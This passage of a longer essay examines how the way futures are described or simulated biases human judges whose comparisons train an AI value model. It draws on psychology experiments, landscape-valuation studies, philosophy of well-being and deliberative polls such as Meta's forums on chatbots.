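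Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested construal level theory with 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants chose between abstract and concrete descriptions of ordinary actions, such as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock" for locking a door. Those who imagined the actions happening next year chose, on average, 0.32 more abstract descriptions out of 19 than those who imagined them happening tomorrow. The standardised effect was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effect was 0.04 for distance in space and 0.03 for likelihood. For social distance it was −0.27, the opposite of the prediction. This was because the abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer, and people chose nicer descriptions for someone similar to themselves. The reversal disappeared when the researchers controlled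 for how nice the descriptions sounded.

Supporters of the theory dispute the result. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* argues that the replication had many inattentive participants, faulty translations and weak manipulations. It also presents a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of distance in time. Inattention alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Calderon and colleagues got the same 0.08 after excluding everyone who failed a comprehension check.

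In their preparatory work, directly asking people to think about events in abstract or concrete terms shifted the same measure by 1.42, about 18 times as much as changing the date. If these numbers carry over, the way a scenario is described has far more influence than a date such as 2080 on whether judges think about abstract values like dignity or practical details like bus routes.

### What the value model learns from length

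A longer account can change a judgment for good reason. If an extra sentence says that anyone may leave the simulated worlds, Ben's rating should go up. Distortion comes from details that would make no difference to anyone's life, such as the colour of the trams, and from the length and quality of the writing itself. A value model that reads the text can learn to respond to these even if no one lists them as features.

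Suppose that 65% of judges prefer future B to future C when B's account is 2,000 words longer, and that 45% do when C's is. If developers collect only the first kind of comparison, the model puts B ahead by 0.62. With both kinds, they can add a term for the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula, just as they would for wording:

- futures plus length: V(B) − V(C) + g = 0.62
- futures minus length: V(B) − V(C) − g = −0.20

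The solution is a gap of 0.21 between the futures and a length effect, g, of 0.41. In this example, adding 2,000 words has about twice the effect of the real difference between B and C. Unlike the wording term, the length term has a natural zero, because two accounts can be equally long. But judges may rank B and C differently after reading 300 words on each than after reading 7,000, and the formula doesn't determine which ranking to prefer.

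The error carries over to the AI system that uses the model. When the system compares two automation laws, it writes out a predicted future for each. If its planner knows more about the first law, that law's account will be longer, and the law will score higher for that reason alone.

Writing quality is harder to measure than length, and like a gloomy tone, it can correlate with the lock by accident. If developers generate all their locked worlds late in the project, using a newer language model that writes better, the better prose will make the lock look less bad. Having one model rewrite the whole collection would fix this.

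### Three partial remedies

Developers can match the detail in each pair by giving both accounts the same length, list of topics and number of named characters. This removes the most obvious advantage, but judges can still end up knowing more about one future than the other. Future B resembles the present, so judges can fill in its gaps from their own lives, while the account of future C uses many of its words to explain how the headsets work. At 7,000 words each, the account of B may be padded and the account of C cramped. Matching also leaves both stories improbable. The council's law could lead to many different futures, so its score should be an average over many stories, even if the two in front of the judge are well matched.

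Using several narrators for each future would help with the sample of one. Developers could pick five residents at random from the simulated population and give each 1,400 words, which would not add to the judge's reading time. In the earlier example, though, there is a 59% chance that all five belong to the contented majority. Deliberately choosing one narrator from the unhappy 10% makes sure that judges hear about them, but that group then gets 20% of the accounts, and judges have to correct for that themselves. If one language model writes all five accounts, they will all reflect its assumptions about what people want.

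Developers could also record how absorbed each judge was by having them rate 15 statements. This takes perhaps two and a half minutes, so adding it to 10,000 judgments would cost about $8,300 at $20 an hour. Developers could then check whether the most absorbed judges gave unusual ratings. But they shouldn't simply subtract the effect of absorption, because a judge may have been absorbed in future C because she loved the idea of living there. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students, found that more absorbed readers also thought the story more realistic, but this correlation doesn't show which came first. Developers also can't compare scores across media. *Transportation into Audio-visual Narratives* gave people the same story as text or as video and found that the scale did not measure the same thing in both.

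Researchers could separate cause from effect by assigning reading instructions at random, as Green and Brock did. Half the judges would read for the story, and half would read as critics looking for gaps. Any systematic difference between the two groups' ratings would then come from the way they read. It would still be unclear which group's ratings to train on, since critics may miss what living in future C would be like, and absorbed readers may miss the locked door.

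## Reading about a future and living in a simulation of it

Developers could also let judges experience a simulation of a future instead of reading about it. A judge who puts on a headset and spends an afternoon in future C sees much of what a reader has to imagine. But she sees only what happens that afternoon, which probably won't include a rare event such as a failure of the servers that run future C's simulated worlds. For two decades, psychologists have studied this difference between reading about risks and experiencing them, mostly with small gambles.

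### Stated odds and sampled odds

People often choose differently when they have read the odds of a gamble (a decision from description) than when they have only seen how it turned out on earlier tries (a decision from experience). Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested 100 students in Haifa. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing the button that would determine their real payment, at two cents a point. Twenty-five students in each group answered each problem. Four of the six problems offered a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble with two possible outcomes, one of which was 0.

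| Gamble | Sure thing | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

One outcome of each gamble is rare, either the 0 or the 32. The readers' choices fit prospect theory, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. The students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome hardly mattered. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

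The students who sampled clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. Of the 25 whose problem included a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw a 32. Hertwig and colleagues think doctors and parents may disagree about vaccines for the same reason. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures after a common childhood vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen a case.

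### How much of the gap is sampling error

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *Decisions from experience = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that the students who sampled had the same attitude to risk as the readers but different information. In their reanalysis of the original data, prospect theory predicted only 27% of the choices made after sampling when they used the true odds, but 69% when they used the proportions that each student had actually seen. It predicted 63% of the readers' choices. In one of the six problems, one button gave a 2.5% chance of winning 32. If 100 people click that button eight times each, about 82 of them will see only zeros, and it is hardly a bias for them to avoid it.

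*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), the largest review, supports much of this argument. It pooled 80 data sets with more than 6,000 participants and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and nearly zero when both options were gambles. In 36% of the trials where people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome.

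But the gap remained even when people had seen accurate samples. Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials where the sampled frequencies were within a tenth of the true odds, and they still found the gap in five of the six problems with enough data. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes in one experiment and found a gap of 9.35 points. Seeing the rare outcome too seldom was the only cause with a significant effect by itself.

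They also estimated how much weight people gave to a 2.5% chance of winning £16. The median participant who read the odds treated it like a 9.6% chance. The median was 4.1% among people who drew cards in the true proportions and could look back at a record of their draws, 1.9% among people without a record, and 1.2% among people whose draws contained the rare card too seldom. Each group had about 40 people or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the weight people give a rare outcome depends on memory as well as on luck in the draws.

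According to newer work, the cause is what people know rather than how they learned it. *The Experience-Experience Gap* compares two tasks that both teach by experience. People favoured gambles with a small chance of a large win only in the task that let them learn the full range of outcomes. A judge touring a simulated city will be closer to people in the other task, because she can't know which possible events she has missed.

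### Twenty simulated years

Suppose that in future A, machines do nearly all the paid work, and each year there is a 1% chance that they fail and the city goes hungry. A judge who lives through 20 separate simulated years has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never seeing a failure. She may then learn a lot about ordinary life without paid work but nothing about the famine.

The effect on the value model depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose an ordinary year in future A is worth 8 points, every year in future B is worth 4, and a year with a failure is worth −1,000. Future A is then worth 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −2 points a year, so B is better. But the 82% of judges who saw no failure compare 8 with 4 and choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 82 choices out of 100 give A a score about 1.5 higher than B's. Adding judges would not correct this error, just as it would not correct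 a bias from wording.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and give the risk too much weight. If a year with a failure is worth only −100, future A is worth 6.9 points a year and is the better choice. A reader who exaggerates the 1% risk roughly as much as Cubitt's readers exaggerated their 2.5% treats it like 4%, gets 0.96 × 8 − 0.04 × 100, or about 3.7, and chooses B. The wording of the risk will matter too, since a 1% yearly chance can also be described as a one-in-three chance of at least one failure in forty years.

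Asking visitors for numerical ratings instead of choices would help. If each visitor rated the average year she lived through, the few terrible ratings would pull the overall average down to about the right value. This works only if the scale can represent a year more than a hundred times as bad as an ordinary year is good, which a scale from 0 to 100 cannot. Longer visits would also help, but a visitor needs about 300 simulated years for a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure. At ten minutes a year, that takes 50 hours, far longer than current simulators can stay consistent.

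### Valuing landscapes by looking at them

A simulation can convey things that a page can't, and environmental economists have tested whether this improves people's answers. They often use choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between versions of a landscape or policy that differ in a few features and in cost. The features usually appear as a table of numbers.

*Reducing gain–loss asymmetry* (Bateman, Day and colleagues, 2009) reports such an experiment, which concerned 274 hectares of low-lying coast in Norfolk, England. The land could become nature reserve, tidal mudflat or farmland, depending on how much people paid for sea defences through their water bills. One group saw the area of each land type as numbers, another saw a computer-generated flight over the resulting landscape, and a third saw both. Each person made 16 choices between the present coast and an alternative.

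People who saw the landscape gave less variable answers. The gap between what they would pay to gain a piece of reserve and what they would demand for losing one was also smaller. An earlier version of the study, a 2006 working paper by Bateman, Jones and colleagues, estimated that this asymmetry was about twice as strong when people saw only numbers. The researchers suspect that few people can judge whether a number of hectares is large or small, just as few know how many entries a music dictionary should have, and that people who are unsure prefer to keep what they already have. If they are right, a simulation might also reduce the effect of describing future A's jobs as lost or as remaining.

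Visual information seems to help people choose correctly when a question has a right answer. Bateman and colleagues cite a study in which people choosing a health insurance plan from a set of ratings picked an inferior one 45% of the time, but only 16% of the time when the researchers added visual information.

The Norfolk flights ran on an ordinary screen, but Mokas, Lizin and colleagues (2021) compared text, video and a virtual reality headset in *Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents' certainty in discrete choice experiments?* Participants imagined living on a street that the municipality wanted to make greener, and chose between arrangements of trees and planters at different costs or keeping the street as it was. People who used the headset were surer of their choices than people who read, and their choices contained the least random error. But the format also changed how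 much people would pay for each kind of greenery, and could change which kind they ranked first.

Developers can correct for a difference in random error. They can multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor c that depends on the format:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (V(A) − V(B))))

If c is 1 for judges with headsets and 0.76 for readers, a true gap of 1.39 shrinks to 1.05 among readers, as it would if a fifth of judges answered at random. A value model trained on both formats without c would underestimate the gap between two futures that only readers had compared. But no positive value of c can change which future ranks first. If readers rank future B first and judges with headsets rank future C first, the developers have two sets of values and must decide which to train on.

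Greater consistency isn't enough to justify choosing the headset. If the simulator always shows the city in sunshine, the judges may well all give the same mistaken answer. Mokas and colleagues cite one study in which people were willing to pay more after seeing a colour photograph than a black-and-white one, and another in which the warmth of the colours affected people's choices. They also included only features that directly affect how a street looks, which suits trees but would leave out most of the differences between futures A, B and C.

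It is also hard to decide how much freedom to give a visitor. Bateman and colleagues used fixed flight paths because people left to explore would have spent very different amounts of time on each choice. But a fixed route shows every judge the same sample of the city, so whoever plans the route decides what counts as typical. If judges choose their own routes, each sees her own small sample, and most will miss the rare things.

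Judges may also be too distracted by the simulation to judge well. *The utilization of immersive virtual environments* (2019) used virtual reality to study cyclists' preferences. The ratings people gave inside the simulation agreed rather poorly between two rounds of the experiment, probably because the headset was new to them and distracted them in the first round. The ratings they gave afterwards were satisfactorily stable. Developers can let judges practise in a neutral scene and collect ratings after the headset comes off.

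### Choices without consequences

A judge who chooses future B doesn't have to live in it or pay for it. Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the difference between what people choose hypothetically and what they choose when the choice is real. Mokas and colleagues warned their participants that people in these experiments tend to pick more expensive options than they would in reality, because earlier work had found that such warnings reduce the bias. They also let participants choose to keep the present street, because leaving out that option can increase the bias.

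The bias probably raises scores most for futures with large losses, because an imagined loss hurts less than a real one. If it raised every score by the same amount, it would do no harm. Suppose a plan for the city offers benefits worth 3 points and raises taxes by an amount that would feel like a loss of 4. People who had to pay the tax would score the plan −1 and reject it. If the imagined tax feels only half as bad, people reading about the plan score it +1, and the value model learns to recommend it.

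Economists can measure the bias for ordinary goods by comparing hypothetical choices with real ones. Fang, Nayga and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned people to make real or hypothetical choices between yogurts, and showed the hypothetical shoppers text, a picture or a virtual-reality version. Nobody can set up the real-choice group for future C, so an experiment like this can't show that the format that works best for yogurt also works for societies.

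Developers could test parts of a future this way. For example, they could offer some judges a real choice between a month's pay for working and a smaller sum for not working, and compare their choices with other judges' hypothetical answers to the same offer. Like the evidence from early retirees, the results would show much less about a city where nobody works.

### Can one judge know several lives?

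Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Developers who put judges into simulations are attempting a modest version of this, and objections to the philosophers' view also apply to their approach.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how the ideal judge could learn what each possible life is like. She might get a report of each life, but some lives are so unlike her own that no report could convey them, just as a description can't convey a taste to someone who has never tasted anything similar. Or she might live each life herself, but then her memories of earlier lives would change how she experiences later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers. A judge who remembers other lives can't experience that life from the inside.

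The judge could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that her reaction would deserve any authority, because suddenly remembering dozens of lives would itself be a strange experience. The judge's memories are also a problem for future C if its residents grew up there. They would have no memory of a time when most people met in person, and a visiting judge can't set hers aside.

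In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) adds that people need certain traits to appreciate certain lives. Someone who loves solitude may be unable to see what is good about a crowded household, however long she lives in one. Developing the traits to appreciate every life would change her so much that she might no longer be the person whose good was in question. It isn't clear why her original self should accept her altered self's advice.

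L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes a related argument about ordinary decisions. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known cases are becoming a parent and, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire can't imagine what it is like, and the vampires who recommend it have acquired a vampire's tastes. Paul suggests that people can still choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become, but a city council could hardly defend an automation law on those grounds.

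Developers who use simulated futures therefore face a trade-off. An afternoon in a simulation of future C probably won't change what a judge values, but it also won't show her what thirty years there would be like. A simulation long enough to do that might change her values, and the developers would then be training the model on preferences she didn't have when she entered it.

A short visit to a simulated future may not be enough. Research on how people predict their own feelings has found that they tend to expect future events to affect them more strongly than they do. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* attributes this to the difference between description and experience. Someone who reads about an event compares it with the present, but after the event the comparison point moves and the same facts feel less intense. A judge who reads about losing her job to a machine feels the whole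 loss at once, and so may a judge on her first simulated afternoon. A resident of future A who has gone without paid work for ten years may rarely think about it.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply to the philosophers in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had, for example from others' reports. Someone who wants to know whether parenthood would suit her can ask parents who resemble her. Another reply, Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), accepts that values change and asks how much weight a decision should give to the values of past, present and future selves. On his approach, the changed judge's opinion counts alongside the original judge's, and somebody has to set the weights.

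A defender of simulation can also point out that people compare very different lives. Emigrants compare two countries, and people who have left a religious order compare life inside with life outside. Their comparisons are partial, but few would call them worthless, and a judge needs to compare only two futures at a time. Sobel's and Rosati's objections are strongest against the idea of a perfect judge who knows every life, and weaker against the claim that a judge who has spent a day in a simulation of future C knows more about it than one who has read a paragraph.

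But the developers need testimony about future C, and no one has lived in it. Testimony from a generator would only reflect its assumptions about how people adapt. The closest real witnesses are people who already spend most of their free time in online games, and they may differ from everyone else in that they wanted to spend their time this way.

### Pairing visits with stated frequencies

Since a page can give the odds and a visit can show what an outcome is like, the obvious remedy is to use both. One way is to give every judge two simulated years of future A, one ordinary and one with a failure, and have her rate each. The developers then apply the odds themselves:

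score = 0.99 × rating of the ordinary year + 0.01 × rating of the failure year

With ratings of 8 and −1,000, the score is about −2, which is the correct answer in the earlier example. Each judge spends two years in simulation instead of 300 and doesn't have to weigh a 1% probability in her head.

The formula adds up separate years, so it has the same faults as the sums that fail to describe the judge who hates switching between machine work and human work. It also leaves out the effect of living with a known risk. Residents who expect a failure sooner or later might store food, distrust the machines and sleep badly even in years when nothing goes wrong. For the simulated ordinary year to show this, its residents must know the odds of a failure too.

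Developers could instead let judges explore freely and state the frequencies alongside what they see. At the end of a visit, the judge might read that she has seen 20 years without a failure and that one year in a hundred has one. This would also tell her that a failure is possible. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* (Hadar and Fox, 2009) traces much of the gap to differences in what people know about which outcomes are possible and which are certain. A log of the years she has visited would serve the same purpose as the record of draws in Cubitt's experiment.

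Judges might still ignore the statement in favour of what they saw, so the design needs testing. Developers could split judges into four groups, who either read about the future or visit it, and either learn the frequencies or don't. If visitors and readers disagree only when they haven't been told the frequencies, the disagreement comes from sampling. Having the same judges do both would show how far each person's answer moves. In *A stated choice experiment to estimate preference for fully automated taxis* (Yin and Cherchi, 2023), participants chose between an ordinary taxi and a driverless one both online and in virtual reality. As with the order of descriptions, half the judges should read first and half should visit first.

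Visitors and readers may still disagree even when both know the odds. The visitors may have learned something about life in the city that the text left out, or they may be reacting to the simulator's sunny weather. Developers can check by showing some visitors the same streets in the rain, and by adding to the text whatever the visitors say changed their minds.

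## Consensus conferences, scenario workshops and deliberative polls

Most of the judges described so far read a page or put on a headset, then answered without discussing the future with anyone. Since the 1980s, governments, universities and, more recently, AI companies have also brought members of the public together to judge new technologies in groups, after hours or days of reading, questioning experts and arguing. The organisers wanted advice on policy and products, but like developers of a value model, they needed people to form a view about something nobody had lived with.

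### The Danish consensus conference

In a consensus conference, a small panel of citizens questions experts in public and then writes a joint report. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the format to the Danish Board of Technology, which in the late 1980s adapted an American procedure for assessing medical technologies by replacing the expert assessors with lay people.

According to *Consensus Conferences*, members of the Danish parliament can ask the Board for a conference several months before they have to deal with a difficult technology, so that the panel's advice arrives in time for the debate. The Board picks 12 to 16 people who don't work in the field, and they spend two weekends discussing a background paper and writing the questions they want answered. The Context Institute explains that the Board then looks for experts with widely differing views to answer them.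 At the final conference the experts testify in public, and the panel writes its report. Perko (2025) points out that the panel doesn't reach its consensus by majority vote or by bargaining. The process takes about six months to organise.

After a 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, the parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme, though it may have had other reasons.

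Panel members write some of the questions themselves. They can ask whether residents may leave the simulated worlds, and call an expert back if the answer is vague, whereas a labeller who has to pick one of two futures can't ask.

### Six imagined technologies

Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describes a larger version on human enhancement, which the three researchers and their colleagues ran in March 2008. Seventy-four people took part at six sites across the United States. The participants at each site met for a weekend, held nine two-hour online sessions with the other sites and with experts, and met for a second weekend to write a report. Each participant received $500.

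Beforehand, everyone got a 61-page background document, which a project manager from the Danish Board helped to review. It contained six short fictional scenes that scientists had vetted for technical plausibility. In one, a brain chip feeds its owner information during sleep. In another, a prison needs no bars because radio signals release sedatives, and finally a fatal dose of narcotics, inside any inmate who walks too far. Several scenes read like advertisements, including the one about the brain chip, which advertises the best sleep ever.

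Participants answered the same questions before and after the forum. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports their views on five of the technologies. For each technology, the remaining participants neither supported nor opposed it.

| Technology | Oppose, before | Oppose, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that send information from brain to brain | 30% | 51% | 31% | 11% |
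| Information fed to the brain during sleep | 27% | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| Drugs that stop prisoners escaping | 41% | 51% | 34% | 26% |
| Bionic eyes that zoom and magnify | 14% | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Implants that detect disease early | 1% | 3% | 89% | 89% |

Among people who took a side, support for bionic eyes fell from 70% before the forum to 45% afterwards. A value model would learn to treat them as an improvement if trained on the first answers and as a loss if trained on the later ones.

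Some opinions moved in favour of the technologies, however. When Cobb asked whether the risks of using nanotechnology for enhancement outweighed the benefits, 55% had no opinion at first and only 3% had none at the end. The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 6% to 28%, and the share who thought the benefits were greater rose from 23% to 46%. If an ordinary labelling job had forced these people to choose on the first day, more than half would have been guessing.

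The participants' average score on six factual questions also rose, from 4.0 to 5.3. But Cobb found that people's scores did not explain their opinions or how those opinions changed. He suggests that the questions had no logical bearing on the opinions, which is plausible, since one question asked what a "transhumanist" is. He also had no comparison group, so the changes could partly come from a month of thinking about the subject and talking about it at home.

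### Scenario workshops

The Danish Board also developed the scenario workshop, which starts from written descriptions of possible futures. *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark* (Andersen and Jæger, 2001) describes a two-day meeting of citizens, policy-makers, business representatives and experts, who read several short scenarios, each with a different solution to the same problem. In the criticism phase, participants draw on their own experience to say what is good and bad about each scenario. In the vision phase, they develop their own futures, often by combining parts of the scenarios. In the realisation phase, they work out obstacles, priorities and who should do what.

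The Board's main case, in 1992, concerned ecologically sustainable housing. Four two-page stories followed a family through a day in 2010. In one, Knud Hansen phones his kitchen on the way home to have the freezer move an eco-meal to the microwave. The stories differed in whether local authorities or the market drove the change, and in whether the solutions relied on technology or on people's habits. A short analysis after each story gave figures such as electricity use per person per day.

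Each workshop had 20 to 25 participants, and everyone attended two. In the first round, people from four communities were grouped by role, so local politicians talked with politicians from the other communities. In the second, people in all four roles from the same community met to agree on a local plan for energy, water and waste. The results contributed to a national plan for urban ecology, which the Danish Ministry of the Environment partly implemented. Andersen and Jæger report that participants found the workshops a useful learning exercise, but nobody monitored the long-term changes in the four communities.

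The four stories form a small factorial design, covering every combination of two yes-or-no features. But all four met Denmark's official targets for saving resources and avoiding pollution, so even if participants had ranked them, the rankings would not have shown how much convenience people would give up for a cleaner environment.

The organisers told participants not to choose between the scenarios or say which was more probable, so a scenario workshop produces criticisms and new futures but no ratings. Developers could use one at the start of their procedure to generate futures for other judges to rate. For example, a group that reads futures A, B and C might write a fourth in which machines do the paid work but residents run the schools and hospitals themselves.

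### Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll produces ratings. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the late 1980s, and Democracy Technologies reports that organisers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. They recruit a representative sample and give everyone a questionnaire. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question a panel of competing experts, and fill in the questionnaire again, without having to reach agreement.

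In October 2023, Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals by video. An automated moderator ran the groups of about ten, managing the speaking queue and encouraging quiet participants to speak. A control group of 1,108 people filled in both questionnaires without joining the discussions.

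Participants learned from the weekend. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (make things up) rose from 39.5% to 60%. Participants also became somewhat more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States.

Two of the proposals provide a check on whether discussion made people more consistent. One would let users interact with chatbots however they like within the law, informed or not. The other would let informed users do whatever they like with chatbots, "including romantic relationships". The table gives the share in favour of each.

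| Country | Any legal use, before | Any legal use, after | Any use including romance, before | Any use including romance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 65% | 64% | 38% | 38% |
| Germany | 50% | 47% | 26% | 37% |
| Spain | 50% | 48% | 30% | 37% |
| United States | 46% | 42% | 37% | 37% |

Romance with a chatbot is legal, so anyone who approves of every legal use also approves of it. Some people may have rejected the other proposal because it sets no legal limit, but mentioning romance probably explains most of the gap. After a weekend of discussion, the gap had shrunk in every country, from 24 points to 10 in Germany but only from 28 to 26 in Brazil. Because what looks like an effect of wording remained, developers who collect answers after a discussion still need to ask each question in several wordings.

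Stanford has run several more of these events. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes an October 2024 round on how AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) should interact with people. In November 2025, six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, backed a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. According to Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get approval before completing an action. Stanford planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

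All of these polls were about rules for products that exist or soon will. In a version for the city, people would rate whole futures, and the panel would include an economist and a sociologist who disagree about what would follow from an automation law.

### Speaking for people not yet born

None of these events includes anyone who will spend their working life in the city of 2080. The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues developed Future Design, a method in which some participants speak for people who aren't yet born.

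Researchers have used a laboratory game to test whether asking someone to speak for future generations changes a group's decisions. Small groups play one after another, like generations. Each group chooses between an option that pays its members more but leaves less for later groups and one that pays them less but protects later groups. In some groups, the experimenters asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Those groups chose the sustainable option markedly more often than the others. Researchers have also used the method in Japanese towns, where some residents discussed local policy as if they already lived several decades in the future.

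Some of the effect may come from people doing what they think the experimenters want, since being told to speak for later generations is a strong hint. The role is also easy in the game, because everyone knows that the later players want money. Someone who speaks for the residents of future C has to guess whether they would miss meeting in person, and that guess will come from her own tastes, so developers would be collecting her opinion rather than the residents'.

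The method can still show whether an answer depends on whose interests the judge has in mind. Developers could ask each judge to compare futures A and C twice, once as herself and once as someone born in the city in 2060. If the answers differ, a single score for each future would hide the difference, and the developers would have to decide how much weight to give each answer.

### Small samples, conformity and influence

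Seventy-four people can't represent a country. Republicans made up only 9% of the participants in the American forum, compared with 27% of the population, because so few of the more than 350 applicants were Republicans. Random recruitment for a deliberative poll is better in principle, but people can still refuse a weekend of discussion. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people to find the 1,545 who took part in Meta's poll. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, gender and education and consider the results generalisable. But about 60% of the participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar less than a year after its launch, which was probably well above the share in the general population. Weighting by age and education wouldn't fully correct this.

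Discussion also makes the sample smaller in effect, because people who have talked to one another no longer give independent answers. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' answers. Suppose ρ is 0.1 after the discussion. The American forum had about 12 people per site, so its 74 participants would count as about 35 independent ones, and a result of 50% would have a margin of about 17 points either way. Meta's 1,545 participants would count as about 840, with a margin of a little over 3 points. A value model that treated every answer as independent would be too confident in both cases.

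Critics also worry that groups push people towards the majority. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people in the minority hear more arguments for the other side because more people hold that view, and that they conform because they are outnumbered. If so, each group should move further in the direction it already leaned, and its members' answers should become more alike. Cobb looked for this at the six sites. On risks and benefits, only one group moved in the predicted direction, and the spread of answers narrowed at only one site. On hopefulness, four groups moved as predicted, but by small amounts that could be due to chance.

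This test is weaker than it looks because the comparison had at most 14 people in each group, so it could have detected only a large shift. Cobb adds that few participants had strong opinions about nanotechnology, so there was little majority pressure to begin with, and that the results could differ for a more divisive subject. Paid work is more divisive, and many people will arrive with firm views on whether future B's law is fair.

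Averages can also hide changes, for instance when equal numbers of people swap sides. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) therefore examines what people said during discussions. When participants voiced support for a position, the group's later opinions tended to move towards it. This link was stronger when the statements were well justified, but not when the arguments were novel. This suggests that the reasons people give matter as well as the amount of support voiced, though people who justify their views well may also be more confident or better liked.

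Conformity probably does more harm to a joint report than to private answers. At the American forum, 81% of participants endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, 16% objected to a few points and 3% objected to many. The reports omit these objections. Developers should therefore train on each person's private answers and treat the report as a record of arguments.

Organisers also influence the result through the material they provide. An advisory committee checked the briefings for Meta's poll, and participants could question experts who disagreed with one another. These steps protect against obvious slant, but even a balanced briefing leaves out some possible futures. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers that used scenarios and quotes the researcher Cynthia Selin's view that scenarios are "always selective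 and political". Meta also chose the countries for its poll, and the next section discusses who should control such choices.

Finally, many of these events have little influence on policy. The Danish parliament may have asked for a panel's advice. Organisers of the American forum told recruits they would produce recommendations for policy-makers, but as *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out, there was no formal link to them. By the end, participants felt more competent to discuss policy but slightly less able to affect it. Cobb blames the missing link and thinks future organisers should provide one. Training a value model on participants' answers would create a very direct link between their answers and an AI system's behaviour, but they would need to know this in advance, because people may answer differently when an AI system will act on what they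 say.

### Hours per future

Ordinary labelling takes five judge-hours per future if ten judges each spend half an hour on it. The events in this section take about a hundred times as many. The estimates in the table assume seven-hour days, 90 participants in the Danish workshops, two hours of reading before the American forum and ten hours of work over Meta's weekend.

| Event | Items judged | Time per person per item | Judge-hours per item |
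|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labelling | 1,000 futures | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Danish housing workshops | 4 scenarios | 7 hours | 630 |
| American forum | 6 scenes | 8 hours | about 590 |
| Meta's 2023 poll | 38 proposals | 16 minutes | about 410 |

Meta's poll used many judge-hours because it had many judges, but each judge spent less time on a proposal than an ordinary labeller would spend on a future. If the aim is for people to think hard about unfamiliar futures, a poll on the city should cover perhaps three or four.

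At the $20 hourly wage in the earlier cost formula, the American forum's 590 hours per scene would cost $11,800, compared with $100 per future for ordinary labelling. A single panel of 12 people spending eight hours on a future would cost $1,920. Larger online events are another compromise. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six dialogues in 2025 that reached more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries.

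Developers could not afford to fit a whole value model this way. A forum that compares six futures gives at most five independent differences. The model with 20 features and their interactions has 210 weights, so it would take at least 42 such forums to determine them all. Developers can get the necessary breadth from ordinary labels and use deliberation to find out where those labels are wrong.

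### Training on answers from before and after

The questionnaires from a deliberative poll show participants' opinions before and after deliberation. The control group's answers show how much opinions would have changed anyway, for example because of the news.

Suppose that 55% of participants prefer future C to future B before the discussion and 35% do afterwards. In the control group, the share goes from 55% to 52%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these shares become gaps in score between C and B:

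- participants: from 0.20 to −0.62, a change of −0.82;
- control group: from 0.20 to 0.08, a change of −0.12;
- effect of the event: −0.82 − (−0.12) = −0.70.

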